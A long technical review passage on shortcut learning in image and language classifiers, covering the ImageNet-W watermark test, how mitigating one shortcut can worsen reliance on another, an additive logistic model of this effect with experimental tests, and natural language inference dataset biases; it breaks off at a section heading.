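The swap did not appear when Alavi re-ran EIIL. Li and colleagues had found an object gap of 24.7 points with a one-epoch reference network, but Alavi found 10.1, the same as under standard training. EIIL reduced the background gap only to 7.2 in the re-run, so the network still relied on the background almost as much as it did under standard training. Alavi also kept the last epoch of each EIIL run instead of using shortcut labels to choose one, which may account for some of the difference.

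Several methods narrowed every gap. SPARE, which groups training pictures by a network's early outputs, reduced the background gap to 7.3 points and the object gap to 6.1 with its original training settings, but the gap was still 45.4 points when both cues were misleading. ShortcutProbe reduced all three gaps to about 3 points, with 94.3% accuracy on data like the training data. It needs no shortcut labels, but it learns to recognise the shortcuts from half of the validation set. In UrbanCars, those pictures are balanced so that neither cue predicts the label, and someone with only the original training data would not have such pictures.

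## Shortcuts that arise on their own in ImageNet

Unlike UrbanCars, ImageNet has shortcuts that nobody planned. It is a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare image networks. One shortcut is a watermark in the class "carton". Many of the training pictures have see-through Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of a person to contact there. Li and colleagues suspect that this link between watermarks and cartons comes from the web itself. They found that ImageNet's pictures with Chinese watermarks come mainly from online shops in China.

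None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes. The lower accuracy could be because the network depends partly on the watermark, although cartons could also be hard to recognise for other reasons.

Li and colleagues describe the shortcut as newly discovered, but *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had already reported it. Its method maps which pixels in each training picture contributed to a network's decision, then groups similar maps within a class. This can reveal a cluster of pictures that the network classifies for an odd reason. For cartons and VGG16, an older network, the method found the Chinese watermark and a second one in Latin letters in the bottom right corner. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant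 Subspaces* (2022), the corner text is unlikely to act as a shortcut, because the usual cropping removes it before the picture reaches the network.

### The ImageNet-W test

Li and colleagues' main addition was ImageNet-W, a test that works on any ImageNet classifier. It consists of the ImageNet validation set with see-through white text across the middle of every picture, repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. The watermark gap is the fall in accuracy over all 1,000 classes when the text is present. The carton gap is the rise in accuracy on the carton pictures, where the watermark helps. On both measures, a larger number means the classifier relies more on the watermark.

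ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the networks in the main comparison, accuracy over all classes fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7. The average fall depends heavily on which networks are included, because the seven ResNet-50s lost between 15 and 27 points and the other twelve networks lost between 3 and 14.

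The watermark gap also includes a loss of accuracy unrelated to cartons, because the text covers part of the picture. Adding the text raised ResNet-50's average predicted probability of "carton" by 7.6 points but lowered its accuracy by 26.7 points. One version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average probability of "carton" rose by 0.01 points.

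When Li and colleagues used the Chinese numerals from one to six as the watermark instead, ResNet-50's watermark gap was 6.1 points and its carton gap was 22. The English word "shortcut" lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 6.4 points, but raised accuracy on cartons by only 8. These results suggest that a watermark's content matters a good deal, and that text resembling the training watermark has the strongest effect, although they conclude that its presence matters rather than its content. They chose the text with the largest gaps, so 26.7 points is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

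### Measuring texture and background

ImageNet has no labels for its shortcuts, so the researchers measured the other two cues with existing test sets. For texture, they used Stylized ImageNet, which uses style transfer to give photographs the texture of other pictures. They also used ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as art, cartoons, embroidery and so on. Each texture gap is the drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs to the test set's images of the same classes.

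The background test uses ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes. One version of the dataset pastes each object onto a background from its own class, and another pastes it onto a background from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. The comparison is fairly clean because both contain pasted objects.

The texture gaps are harder to interpret. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise a related test in which style transfer combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, because the transferred "texture" also includes colours and pieces of outline. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture instead, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. A large fall on Stylized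 ImageNet may therefore reflect damaged shapes as well as reliance on texture.

### Treating one cue at a time

Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using original pictures together with edited copies. They tried three kinds of edit:

- Watermark edits add random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters to pictures of any class, varying their size and position.
- Texture edits repaint the pictures by style transfer.
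- Background edits cut out the object and paste it onto a background from another class.

| Last layer | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not retrained | 76.1 | 26.6 | 40 | 69.0 | 56.0 | 5.5 |
| Retrained without edits | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Watermark edits | 76.3 | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
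| Texture edits | 75.9 | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.7 |
| Background edits | 76.0 | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |

Each edit narrowed the gaps for its own cue. Texture and background edits also raised the carton gap from 30 to 36. Watermark edits cut the carton gap to 14 and left the gaps for the other cues almost unchanged.

The proposed explanation is that the first two edits leave the watermark in the picture. Style transfer replaces surface texture but keeps outlines, including those of the watermark's characters. It can even make a faint watermark on a white background easier to see. Background edits keep the watermark because it lies over the carton. After either edit, the watermark still predicts "carton", while the edited cue, texture or background, has become less useful. Li and colleagues support this explanation with example pictures, but they did not repeat the texture edits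 on cartons without watermarks.

The explanation is reasonable, but the effect it is meant to explain is small. With 50 carton pictures, each is worth two points, so the rise from 30 to 36 is three pictures. Retraining the last layer without any edits narrowed the carton gap from 40 to 30, or five pictures. The gap can also widen because a network gets fewer cartons right without the watermark, and the results don't list those accuracies separately. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which also tests networks by pasting the carton watermark onto other pictures, notes the small number of evaluation pictures too. A second version of the watermark test, built on a newer set of ImageNet pictures, has only ten cartons.

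The watermark misleads in the other 999 classes, so the all-class results are a better test of the whac-a-mole effect in the strict sense. Accuracy on watermarked pictures, calculated by subtracting the watermark gap from ordinary accuracy, is 51.0% after retraining without edits, 50.0% with texture edits and 51.0% with background edits. By this measure, background edits did no harm, while texture edits lowered accuracy by one point, about half of which matches the loss on ordinary pictures. With 50,000 test pictures, a one-point difference is probably not just due to which pictures were chosen, but the researchers describe repeated runs only for UrbanCars. On Alavi's bird photographs, whose watermark was modelled on ImageNet-W, random backgrounds did more harm where only the watermark misled.

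Retraining only the last layer may understate what an edit can do, because the earlier layers cannot change. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on stylised pictures had a larger carton gap than the standard network (52 compared with 40) and a larger background gap (7.8 compared with 5.5). But the watermark raised the stylised network's average probability of "carton" over all classes by less, 4.9 points compared with 7.6, so the two measures of reliance on the watermark disagree here too.

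### General methods

Li and colleagues also retrained the last layer with methods that target no particular cue, such as CutMix, JTT and EIIL. They report that each of these methods, and each of the three targeted edits, amplified at least one shortcut. In the supporting table, they mark 28 increases relative to standard training, but 19 of them are no more than 10% of the original gap. Six of the other nine are increases in the carton gap of two to four pictures each.

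Two of the remaining three come from EIIL, which raised the watermark gap from 25.4 to 33.5 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 6.4. EIIL did not so much trade one shortcut for another as make the network worse at nearly everything. The Stylized ImageNet gap, which is meant to measure reliance on texture, fell from 69.4 to 66.0, but only because ordinary accuracy dropped by almost five points while accuracy on the stylised pictures dropped by less, from about 7.0% to 5.5%.

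The carton results also change direction when the whole network is trained, so they are weak evidence of how a method performs in general. With last-layer retraining, AugMix raised the carton gap from 30 to 38 and DebiAN raised it to 36. With full training, AugMix lowered the gap from 40 to 36 and DebiAN lowered it to 30.

The background results from full training are better evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. The background gap rose for nine of the ten methods, including training on stylised pictures. Under spectral decoupling it nearly doubled, from 5.5 to 10.9 points, while accuracy on watermarked pictures rose from 49.5% to 54.1%. The model seems to have relied less on the watermark and more on the background, although its ordinary accuracy also fell by about six points.

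### Comparing pretrained models

Larger models trained on other data have different strengths and weaknesses. The table compares models that share one design, the large vision transformer. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures before it was trained on ImageNet. MAE was first trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. CLIP had no extra training on ImageNet.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | Background gap |
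|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 6.1 | 34 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 6.5 |
| SWAG, last layer trained on ImageNet | 85.1 | 5.7 | 6 | 60.3 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| SWAG, all layers trained on ImageNet | 88.1 | 3.2 | 20 | 63.5 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| CLIP | 76.6 | 4.5 | 12 | 61.3 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| MAE | 86.0 | 4.4 | 22 | 62.5 | 36.5 | 3.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that many such models mitigate some shortcuts but amplify others. SEER, which learned from a billion unlabeled Instagram pictures, had a smaller carton gap than a standard network of the same design (18 versus 32) but a larger background gap (7.1 versus 6.4).

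These comparisons show that models rely on different mixes of cues, but not how mitigating one shortcut affects reliance on the others. The models differ in their data and training methods, and nobody designed the pretraining to remove the watermark or any other single shortcut. The two versions of SWAG come closest to a controlled comparison, although training all the layers on ImageNet, instead of only the last one, is ordinary training and not a mitigation. It came with a smaller background gap and a larger carton gap, possibly because it let the watermarked cartons shape the earlier layers too.

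Some of the apparent increases also come from higher ordinary accuracy. SWAG with all layers trained has a larger Stylized ImageNet gap than the standard network, but it correctly classifies 24.6% of those pictures, which have misleading texture, while the standard network classifies 18.2% correctly. MAE also does better than the standard network, at 23.5%.

More data does not necessarily remove a shortcut. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of up to two billion captioned web images. Versions of CLIP trained on LAION had carton gaps of 12 to 16 points.

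### Tests from 2025 and 2026

All of these networks date from 2023 or earlier. *SwordBench* (2026) adapts ImageNet-W to ten classes and writes the name of a wrong class, such as "church", across the picture. This misled CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, but apparently not DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. This shortcut differs from the one in ImageNet-W, because a model can connect the word "church" with churches without having seen watermarked churches in training.

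In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured how much models that answer questions about pictures rely on written text and on the surrounding scene. To test reliance on the scene, they erased an object but left the things that usually appear with it, then asked whether the object was there. To test reliance on text, they pasted in a sentence denying that a visible object was present. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of reliance was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 0.20. Models that rely less on text may tend to rely more on the scene, but the data are also compatible with no relationship. Like the comparison of SWAG and CLIP, this study compares finished models without mitigating either shortcut.

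In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared mitigation methods on a large vision transformer. They added watermarks of varying size, colour and position to the nine classes of ImageNet-9, then tested the network with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both. None of the nine general methods, which included CutMix, JTT and EIIL, changed accuracy on any of these tests by more than 0.6 points. On a 200-class version, EIIL lost between 4.8 and 6.3 points on all three tests, a general decline similar to the one on ImageNet. These methods mitigated either cue too little to show whether removing one would increase reliance on the other.

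Editing several cues together has given better results. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds at varying positions and sizes. Networks trained on these images relied less on the background and on the object's central position and size, and ImageNet accuracy rose by up to six points. The method varies all three cues at once, so the gains don't show how reliance on an unedited cue changes. The carton watermark would probably remain unedited, since it lies over the object and would often be cut out with it.

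## Why treating one shortcut can hurt: a linear model and its tests

On UrbanCars, treating one shortcut usually widened the gap for the other. On ImageNet the effect was smaller and less consistent. Alavi analyzes a classifier simple enough to solve exactly, uses it to predict when the effect should occur, and then tests those predictions on deep networks.

### The additive rule

Alavi's model has two equally common labels, one core cue and any number of shortcuts. In each example, every cue either matches the label or points to the wrong one. Among examples with the same label, the cues are independent, so knowing that the background points to the wrong label doesn't help predict whether the side object does. The core cue can also be wrong, as when the body of a car is ambiguous. Covering a shortcut means replacing its value in every training example with a random one, so it matches the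 label only half the time.

The salience of a cue is log(u/(1 − u)), where u is the share of training examples in which the cue matches the label and log is the natural logarithm. Salience is 0 for a cue that matches half the time, 2.20 for one that matches 90% of the time, 2.94 at 95%, and 4.60 at 99%.

Groups differ in which shortcuts mislead, but we assume for now that the core cue is right in all of them. A group's margin is the salience of the core cue, plus the salience of each uncovered shortcut that matches the label, minus the salience of each uncovered shortcut that misleads. The classifier gets the group right if the margin is positive and wrong otherwise.

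For logistic regression, the rule follows from how cues combine. Suppose the background matches the type of car 95% of the time. A city background then appears with 95% of city cars and 5% of country cars, so it multiplies the odds of a city car by 95/5, or 19. Because the cues are independent for a given label, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor. The logarithm of each factor is that cue's salience, so the saliences add. Logistic regression estimates the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the cues. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest when this estimate equals the true value, so each cue contributes exactly its salience. A covered shortcut multiplies the odds by 50/50, or 1, so it contributes nothing.

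If one label is rarer than the other, every group with that label starts with a lower margin. With a split of 20% to 80%, the margin is lower by 1.39.

The derivation fails if the core cue and the uncovered shortcuts match the label in every training example. Their saliences would be infinite, and many weightings would fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then moves towards the max-margin solution. Among weightings of the same overall size, this solution keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. Any weight on a covered shortcut would push some examples closer to the boundary, so covered shortcuts again get no weight. The solution weights every other cue in proportion to its magnitude in the input, which is roughly how prominent it is.

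The additive rule still holds for a max-margin classifier, but a cue's salience is now the square of its magnitude and no longer depends on its reliability. The classifier will use a prominent shortcut even when the core cue alone is enough to classify every training example correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose the body of a car matches the label 90% of the time, and the background and the side object each match it 95% of the time. The rule for logistic regression gives these margins:

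| Covered shortcuts | Both match | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.69 |
| Object | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Background and object | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

When only the background is misleading, covering the object removes the cue that was offsetting the background. The margin falls to 2.197 − 2.944, or about −0.75, so the classifier gets the answer wrong. When both shortcuts are misleading, the margin rises from −3.69 to −0.75, but the answer is still wrong. The classifier now fails on two groups instead of one. Covering the background as well makes it correct on every group.

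In the middle row, the classifier has stopped using the car. It uses only the body and the background, and it follows the background whenever they disagree because the background is more reliable.

Coverage also lowers accuracy on data like the training data. With no coverage, the classifier picks the answer that at least two of the three cues support, and is right 98.8% of the time. Covering the object lowers that to 95%, and covering both shortcuts lowers it to 90%. Accuracy falls because the core cue can fail, so the shortcuts contain useful information that the classifier then ignores.

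### What more coverage guarantees

The groups where every uncovered shortcut misleads always have the lowest margin. Covering one more shortcut removes one subtraction from that margin, so the lowest margin rises. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, but it may not improve. In the example, it stays at zero until the mitigation covers both shortcuts.

Individual groups have no such guarantee. When the newly covered shortcut matched a group's label, that group's margin falls by the shortcut's salience. In this model, the whac-a-mole effect occurs exactly when such a group's old margin was positive but no larger than the salience lost, so its answer changes from right to wrong.

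Not every shortcut has to be covered. It is enough for the core cue to outweigh all the uncovered shortcuts combined, and covering the most salient shortcuts first is the quickest way to reach that point. Alavi illustrates this with a core cue that matches the label 80% of the time and three shortcuts that match it 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Standard training gets two of the eight groups wrong. Covering the strongest shortcut raises that to four, although the lowest margin improves from −4.0 to −1.0. Covering the 88% shortcut as well makes all eight groups right, even with the weakest left uncovered. An engineer who stopped after the first treatment might therefore conclude that it had backfired.

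In the logistic case, each weight depends only on the reliability and magnitude of its own cue, so covering one shortcut leaves the weights on the others unchanged. Therefore, when the gap for an untreated shortcut widens, the cause is the lost support of the covered shortcut, not greater reliance on the untreated one.

In the max-margin case, the overall size of the weights is fixed, so covering one shortcut raises the weights on all the remaining cues by the same factor. In one of Alavi's simulations, the weight on an uncovered shortcut rose from 0.467 to 0.548, while the weight on the core rose from 0.583 to 0.685. Because only the relative sizes of the weights affect a classifier's answers, and these stayed the same, the new errors here also come from lost support.

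### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

Alavi first fitted logistic regression to simulated data that met the model's assumptions. With 100,000 examples, the fitted classifiers disagreed with the rule on 0.39% of 7,680 group results, and all the disagreements were near ties. In a separate set of simulations, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. These results confirm the algebra and show that the rule works with finite data, but they aren't evidence about deep networks.

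In the simulations, the losses also depended on editing every example. When only half of the training examples had randomised shortcuts, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A shortcut that originally matched the label 90% of the time would still match it 70% of the time afterwards. It would keep a salience of about 0.85, and therefore some of its support for other groups.

For deep networks, Alavi used small photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and added four shortcuts to each:

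- a black or white patch in the corner
- a slight red or blue tint
- a green or magenta border
- faint horizontal or vertical stripes.

Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. Alavi trained a small image network, a ResNet-18, from scratch five times for each of the 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, and tested every network on all 16 groups.

The animals were the weakest cue. Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on data like the training data and 0% on the worst group, while a network with all four shortcuts covered reached about 73%. According to the rule, worst-group accuracy should then stay near zero until the last shortcut is covered. It averaged 0.1% with one shortcut covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four.

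Adding one shortcut at a time to the covered set gives 512 before-and-after comparisons of group accuracy. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. In groups where the newly covered shortcut matched the label and an uncovered one conflicted with it, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

Predicting the sign of each change is a fairly easy test, because about half of the significant changes were gains in groups where the newly covered shortcut had been misleading, and any working mitigation should produce those. Checking whether the effects add up is a harder test. Alavi measured how much each shortcut lowered the network's output on each picture when it was the only misleading one. In groups where several shortcuts were misleading, the sums of these effects predicted accuracy to within one point on average. This strongly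 supports the additive part of the model.

One prediction failed. If every misleading shortcut is already covered, covering one that matches the label should change nothing, but accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points on average, and by 24.5 points when the newly covered shortcut was the last one left. The prediction assumes that the core cue is right, but the network could not tell many of these cats and dogs apart by that cue and had relied on the matching shortcuts to classify them correctly. The model does allow for this loss if the core cue can be wrong, and it is the same loss as the fall from 98.8% to 90% in the worked example.

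The salience formula also predicted poorly. It implies that four equally reliable shortcuts have equal salience, but under standard training the measured effects were about 7.5 for the patch, 7.4 for the border, and 3.6 each for the tint and the stripes.

The weights on uncovered shortcuts did not always stay the same either. One of the five standard networks hardly used the stripes, and randomising them changed its output by only 0.08 on average. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, its reliance on the stripes increased, and randomising them changed its output by 2.97. Reliance did not increase in general, however. Across the whole experiment, the average effect of an uncovered shortcut was 5.27, slightly below the 5.50 under standard training.

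### Eight shortcuts, four of them covered

Alavi tested whether training a network to ignore some shortcuts teaches it to ignore shortcuts in general. The test added four more small shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures, such as a coloured stripe and a checkerboard texture, and covered only the original four. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% across the fifteen groups in which only new shortcuts were misleading. Eleven of these groups lost accuracy and the other four stayed the same. In those four, only one shortcut was misleading, and the other three new shortcuts still outweighed it.

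The result is clear evidence that the treatment did not carry over to untreated shortcuts, but it does not show that the network relied on them more than before. A network that ignored the animal and used only the four new shortcuts would average 46.7% on these groups, regardless of how it weighted the shortcuts.

To see why, suppose a cat picture has two new shortcuts that point to "dog" and two that point to "cat". A dog picture can have the same four shortcuts, except that the two pointing to "cat" are now the misleading ones. The network must give both pictures the same answer, so it gets one right and one wrong. Fourteen of the groups pair off this way, and accuracy across them averages 50%. In the remaining group, all four shortcuts mislead and the network scores zero. The observed 47.3% is almost exactly what losing the support of the original four shortcuts would produce.

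### Two shortcuts on bird photographs

The cats and dogs were an extreme case because the core cue was so weak. In Waterbirds-2S, which adds a watermark to the bird photographs, the bird is a strong cue. The background matches the label in 95% of training pictures, and the watermark matches it in 90%. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

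| Covered shortcuts | Neither misleads | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Background and watermark | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 3.8 points where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose here too, and covering both shortcuts brought every group to about 98%. Going from covering neither shortcut to covering one, and from one to both, gives 16 changes in group accuracy. Twelve of these were at least one point in the same direction in every run, and all 12 were in the predicted direction.

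The rule did not predict any losses, let alone their size. Switching a cue from matching to misleading changes the output by twice the cue's salience, so the measured effects must be halved before they are used in the rule. This gives average saliences of about 4.7 for the bird and 3.5 for the background and watermark combined. With those averages, the standard network should already classify every group correctly. The errors come from individual pictures in which the bird is unusually hard to recognise or a shortcut is unusually strong.

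Reliance on the untreated shortcut also appeared to grow. Randomizing the backgrounds raised the watermark's effect, and covering the watermark raised the background's effect from 4.4 to 5.0. Such growth cannot occur in the logistic model. Alavi's experiments with CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions, help show how much this growth matters. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| CLIP training | Covered shortcut | Effect of the other shortcut, before → after | Accuracy where only the other shortcut misleads (%), before → after |
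|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Background | 2.6 → 4.0 | 98.4 → 94.8 |
| All layers | Watermark | 2.6 → 4.1 | 96.2 → 90.1 |
| Last layer only | Background | 5.6 → 4.9 | 96.2 → 89.5 |
| Last layer only | Watermark | 5.5 → 5.6 | 94.5 → 84.2 |

The uncovered shortcut's effect grew by more than half when all the layers could change. When only the last layer could change, the effect barely grew or even shrank, yet accuracy fell further. A last layer trained on fixed features is a linear classifier, the kind the model describes. Its accuracy losses seem to come mainly from lost support, even after allowing for differences in output scale between networks.

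### Removing a shortcut when data are scarce

In an earlier paper, *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that removing one shortcut can increase the weight on another. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In their setting, the core features determine the number exactly, each shortcut is a weighted sum of core features, and there are fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights therefore fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple cases.

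One of their examples has three core features, and the target is twice their sum. The first shortcut equals the first core feature minus three times the second, and the other shortcut equals the first core feature minus three times the third. In the only training example, the core features are 1, 0 and 0, so both shortcuts equal 1 and the target is 2.

With both shortcuts available, the smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on the first core feature and 2/3 on each shortcut. Removing the second shortcut leaves the first core feature and the first shortcut, whose weights must still sum to 2, so each rises to 1. This makes the regression more sensitive to the first shortcut.

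The removal increases errors for some groups and reduces them for others. Through the first shortcut, the regression implicitly gives the second core feature a weight of −2 before the removal and −3 afterwards, which is further from the true weight of 2. Errors therefore grow on examples in which that feature varies a lot. The implicit weight on the third core feature moves from −2 to 0, which is closer to the truth, so errors shrink where that feature varies.

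The weights on the first core feature and the remaining shortcut grow by the same factor, as in Alavi's max-margin case. This shared increase doesn't change a classifier's answers, but it does change the number a regression model predicts. The growth also depends on the two shortcuts overlapping in the training data. By Khani and Liang's general formula, removing one shortcut would not change the other's weight if the two did not overlap.

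Removing a shortcut can raise the error even when it is the only one. When examples are scarce, some core features never vary in the training data, and the regression gives them no weight. A shortcut that contains those features in roughly the right proportion makes up for the missing information. Khani and Liang show that removal can raise the error even if the shortcut is statistically independent of the target in both the training and the test data, so balancing a dataset is not enough to make removal safe.

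Khani and Liang found similar trade-offs in small neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled examples. In one task, the network had to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and a separate input indicated whether they were wearing earrings. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy on faces with earrings but no lipstick rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, while accuracy on faces with both fell from 95.0% to 84.1%. As in Alavi's tests, accuracy fell where the removed cue had supported the right answer. Khani and Liang also report that removing hair colour made a network less robust to changes in earrings, which is closer to one shortcut replacing another.

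These experiments are a limited guide to image editing, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs after the separate input was removed. The effect also seems to require scarce data. In a similar task with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between networks with and without the shortcut shrank as the number of training examples grew.

Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with unlabelled data. They used the network with the shortcut to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without the shortcut on those labels. This second network's overall accuracy on the lipstick task was 83.2%, and changing the earrings input could not affect its predictions.

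### Which cues a network learns

Alavi's logistic formula depends only on how reliable a cue is. Real networks also favour cues that are easy to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. This could explain why equally reliable patches and stripes had such different effects on the cat and dog networks.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse the start of training with an approximation for very wide networks. They assume that separate parts of the network process the core feature and the shortcut. At first, the network's output grows in the direction of the core feature at a rate proportional to that feature's strength, which is roughly how easily the network can use it. It grows in the direction of the shortcut at a rate proportional to the shortcut's strength multiplied by (2α − 1), where α is the share of examples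 in which the shortcut matches the label. The factor is 2α − 1 because examples where the shortcut misleads cancel some of those where it matches.

A shortcut that matches 95% of the time has a factor of 0.9, so the network learns it faster than the core if the shortcut is just over 1.1 times as strong as the core. At 70%, the shortcut would have to be 2.5 times as strong. When the network learns the shortcut faster, its error on examples where the shortcut misleads rises before it falls. Fazla and Hashemi saw the same order of learning in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, whose response to backgrounds alone settled much sooner than its response to birds alone.

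A shortcut's advantage can also last beyond early training. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks learn faster from the features of large clusters of similar examples, such as waterbirds on water. If the examples within the clusters vary, those features also influence the trained network more. A penalty that keeps the margins from growing does not necessarily remove this influence, so Lim and colleagues conclude that the max-margin tendency is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

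*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a small non-linear network. The core task is to tell whether two binary features differ, which requires both features, whereas the shortcut predicts the label by itself. The paper proves that the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

Simplicity bias could explain how treating one shortcut leads to a real increase in reliance on another. Once a network classifies most training examples correctly with an easy cue, little error remains to make it learn harder ones. If a mitigation makes the easy cue useless, the error returns and the network has to learn something else, which may be the core feature or the next easiest shortcut. The network that began to use the faint stripes fits this explanation, although a single network is weak evidence.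 The logistic model cannot show the effect because it describes the end of training with unlimited data, when every useful cue already has its full weight.

### When the cues are correlated

Alavi's results depend on the cues being independent for a given label. They can change considerably if two shortcuts tend to mislead in the same pictures.

In an extreme version of the worked example, the object always agrees with the background in training, so both match the label in the same 95% of pictures. Seeing both gives no more evidence than seeing one, so their combined salience is 2.94. Training that favours small weights splits this evenly, giving each shortcut 1.47. The margin is 2.20 when only the background is misleading, because the two shortcuts cancel, and −0.75 when both are.

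Now suppose an engineer randomises the object. The background alone must account for the full 2.94, so its weight doubles and the network actually relies more on it. The margin where only the background misleads falls from 2.20 to −0.75, so that group is now misclassified. The margin where both mislead stays at −0.75, so the worst group does not improve. With independent shortcuts, the same treatment would have raised the lowest margin from −3.69 to −0.75.

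Most real shortcuts probably lie between these extremes, as lipstick and heavy make-up do in the celebrity photographs. The case for treating two shortcuts together gets stronger as they overlap more.

A shortcut can also be correlated with the core feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes this problem in language models that learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers tend to be longer, for example, length gains weight because it directly predicts which answer wins. Length can also gain weight because longer answers tend to have other qualities that make them better. The paper calls this second route leakage. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove either source of reliance.

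The remedy in *Selective Tie Learning* is to add pairs that are equal on the core features but differ on the shortcut, and to choose the winner of each pair at random. In those pairs the shortcut does not predict the winner, and there is no difference in quality for it to correlate with.

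## Natural language inference: does removing one bias help or hurt on others?

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside".

Many of the task's shortcuts come from how people wrote the data. For the two standard training sets, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes the habits this encouraged. Workers often wrote a contradiction by negating the premise, so words like "not" and "never" came to predict contradiction. They could write a neutral hypothesis by adding a reason, so "because" came to predict neutral. Hypotheses that reuse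 the premise's words are often true, and typical hypothesis length differs between labels. Researchers in this field call such cues dataset biases, which are different from stereotypes. However, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports similar side effects when developers try to reduce stereotypes.

Some of these cues are strong. He and colleagues trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labeled 61.8% of SNLI pairs and 52.5% of MNLI pairs. The baseline, always giving the most common label, would score about 35%. Length is a much weaker cue. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on sentence lengths alone, and it reached 41.3% on MNLI, about six points above the baseline.

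### Tests where a shortcut misleads

HANS, a test by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, checks whether a model relies on word overlap. In every pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Half of the pairs are labeled "entailment", and the rest share a single label that combines neutral and contradiction, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. In some pairs, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". In others, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". The hypothesis can also be a complete clause of the premise, but "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept".

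The "hard" subsets target cues in the hypothesis. To make one for SNLI, Gururangan et al. trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses and kept the test pairs it got wrong. He et al. give an example of the kind of pair such a subset is meant to include, "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", where the negation suggests a contradiction but the correct label is neutral. Liu et al. also use a smaller test, drawn from MNLI, in which a surface pattern in the hypothesis points to the wrong label.

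### Training against a bias-only model

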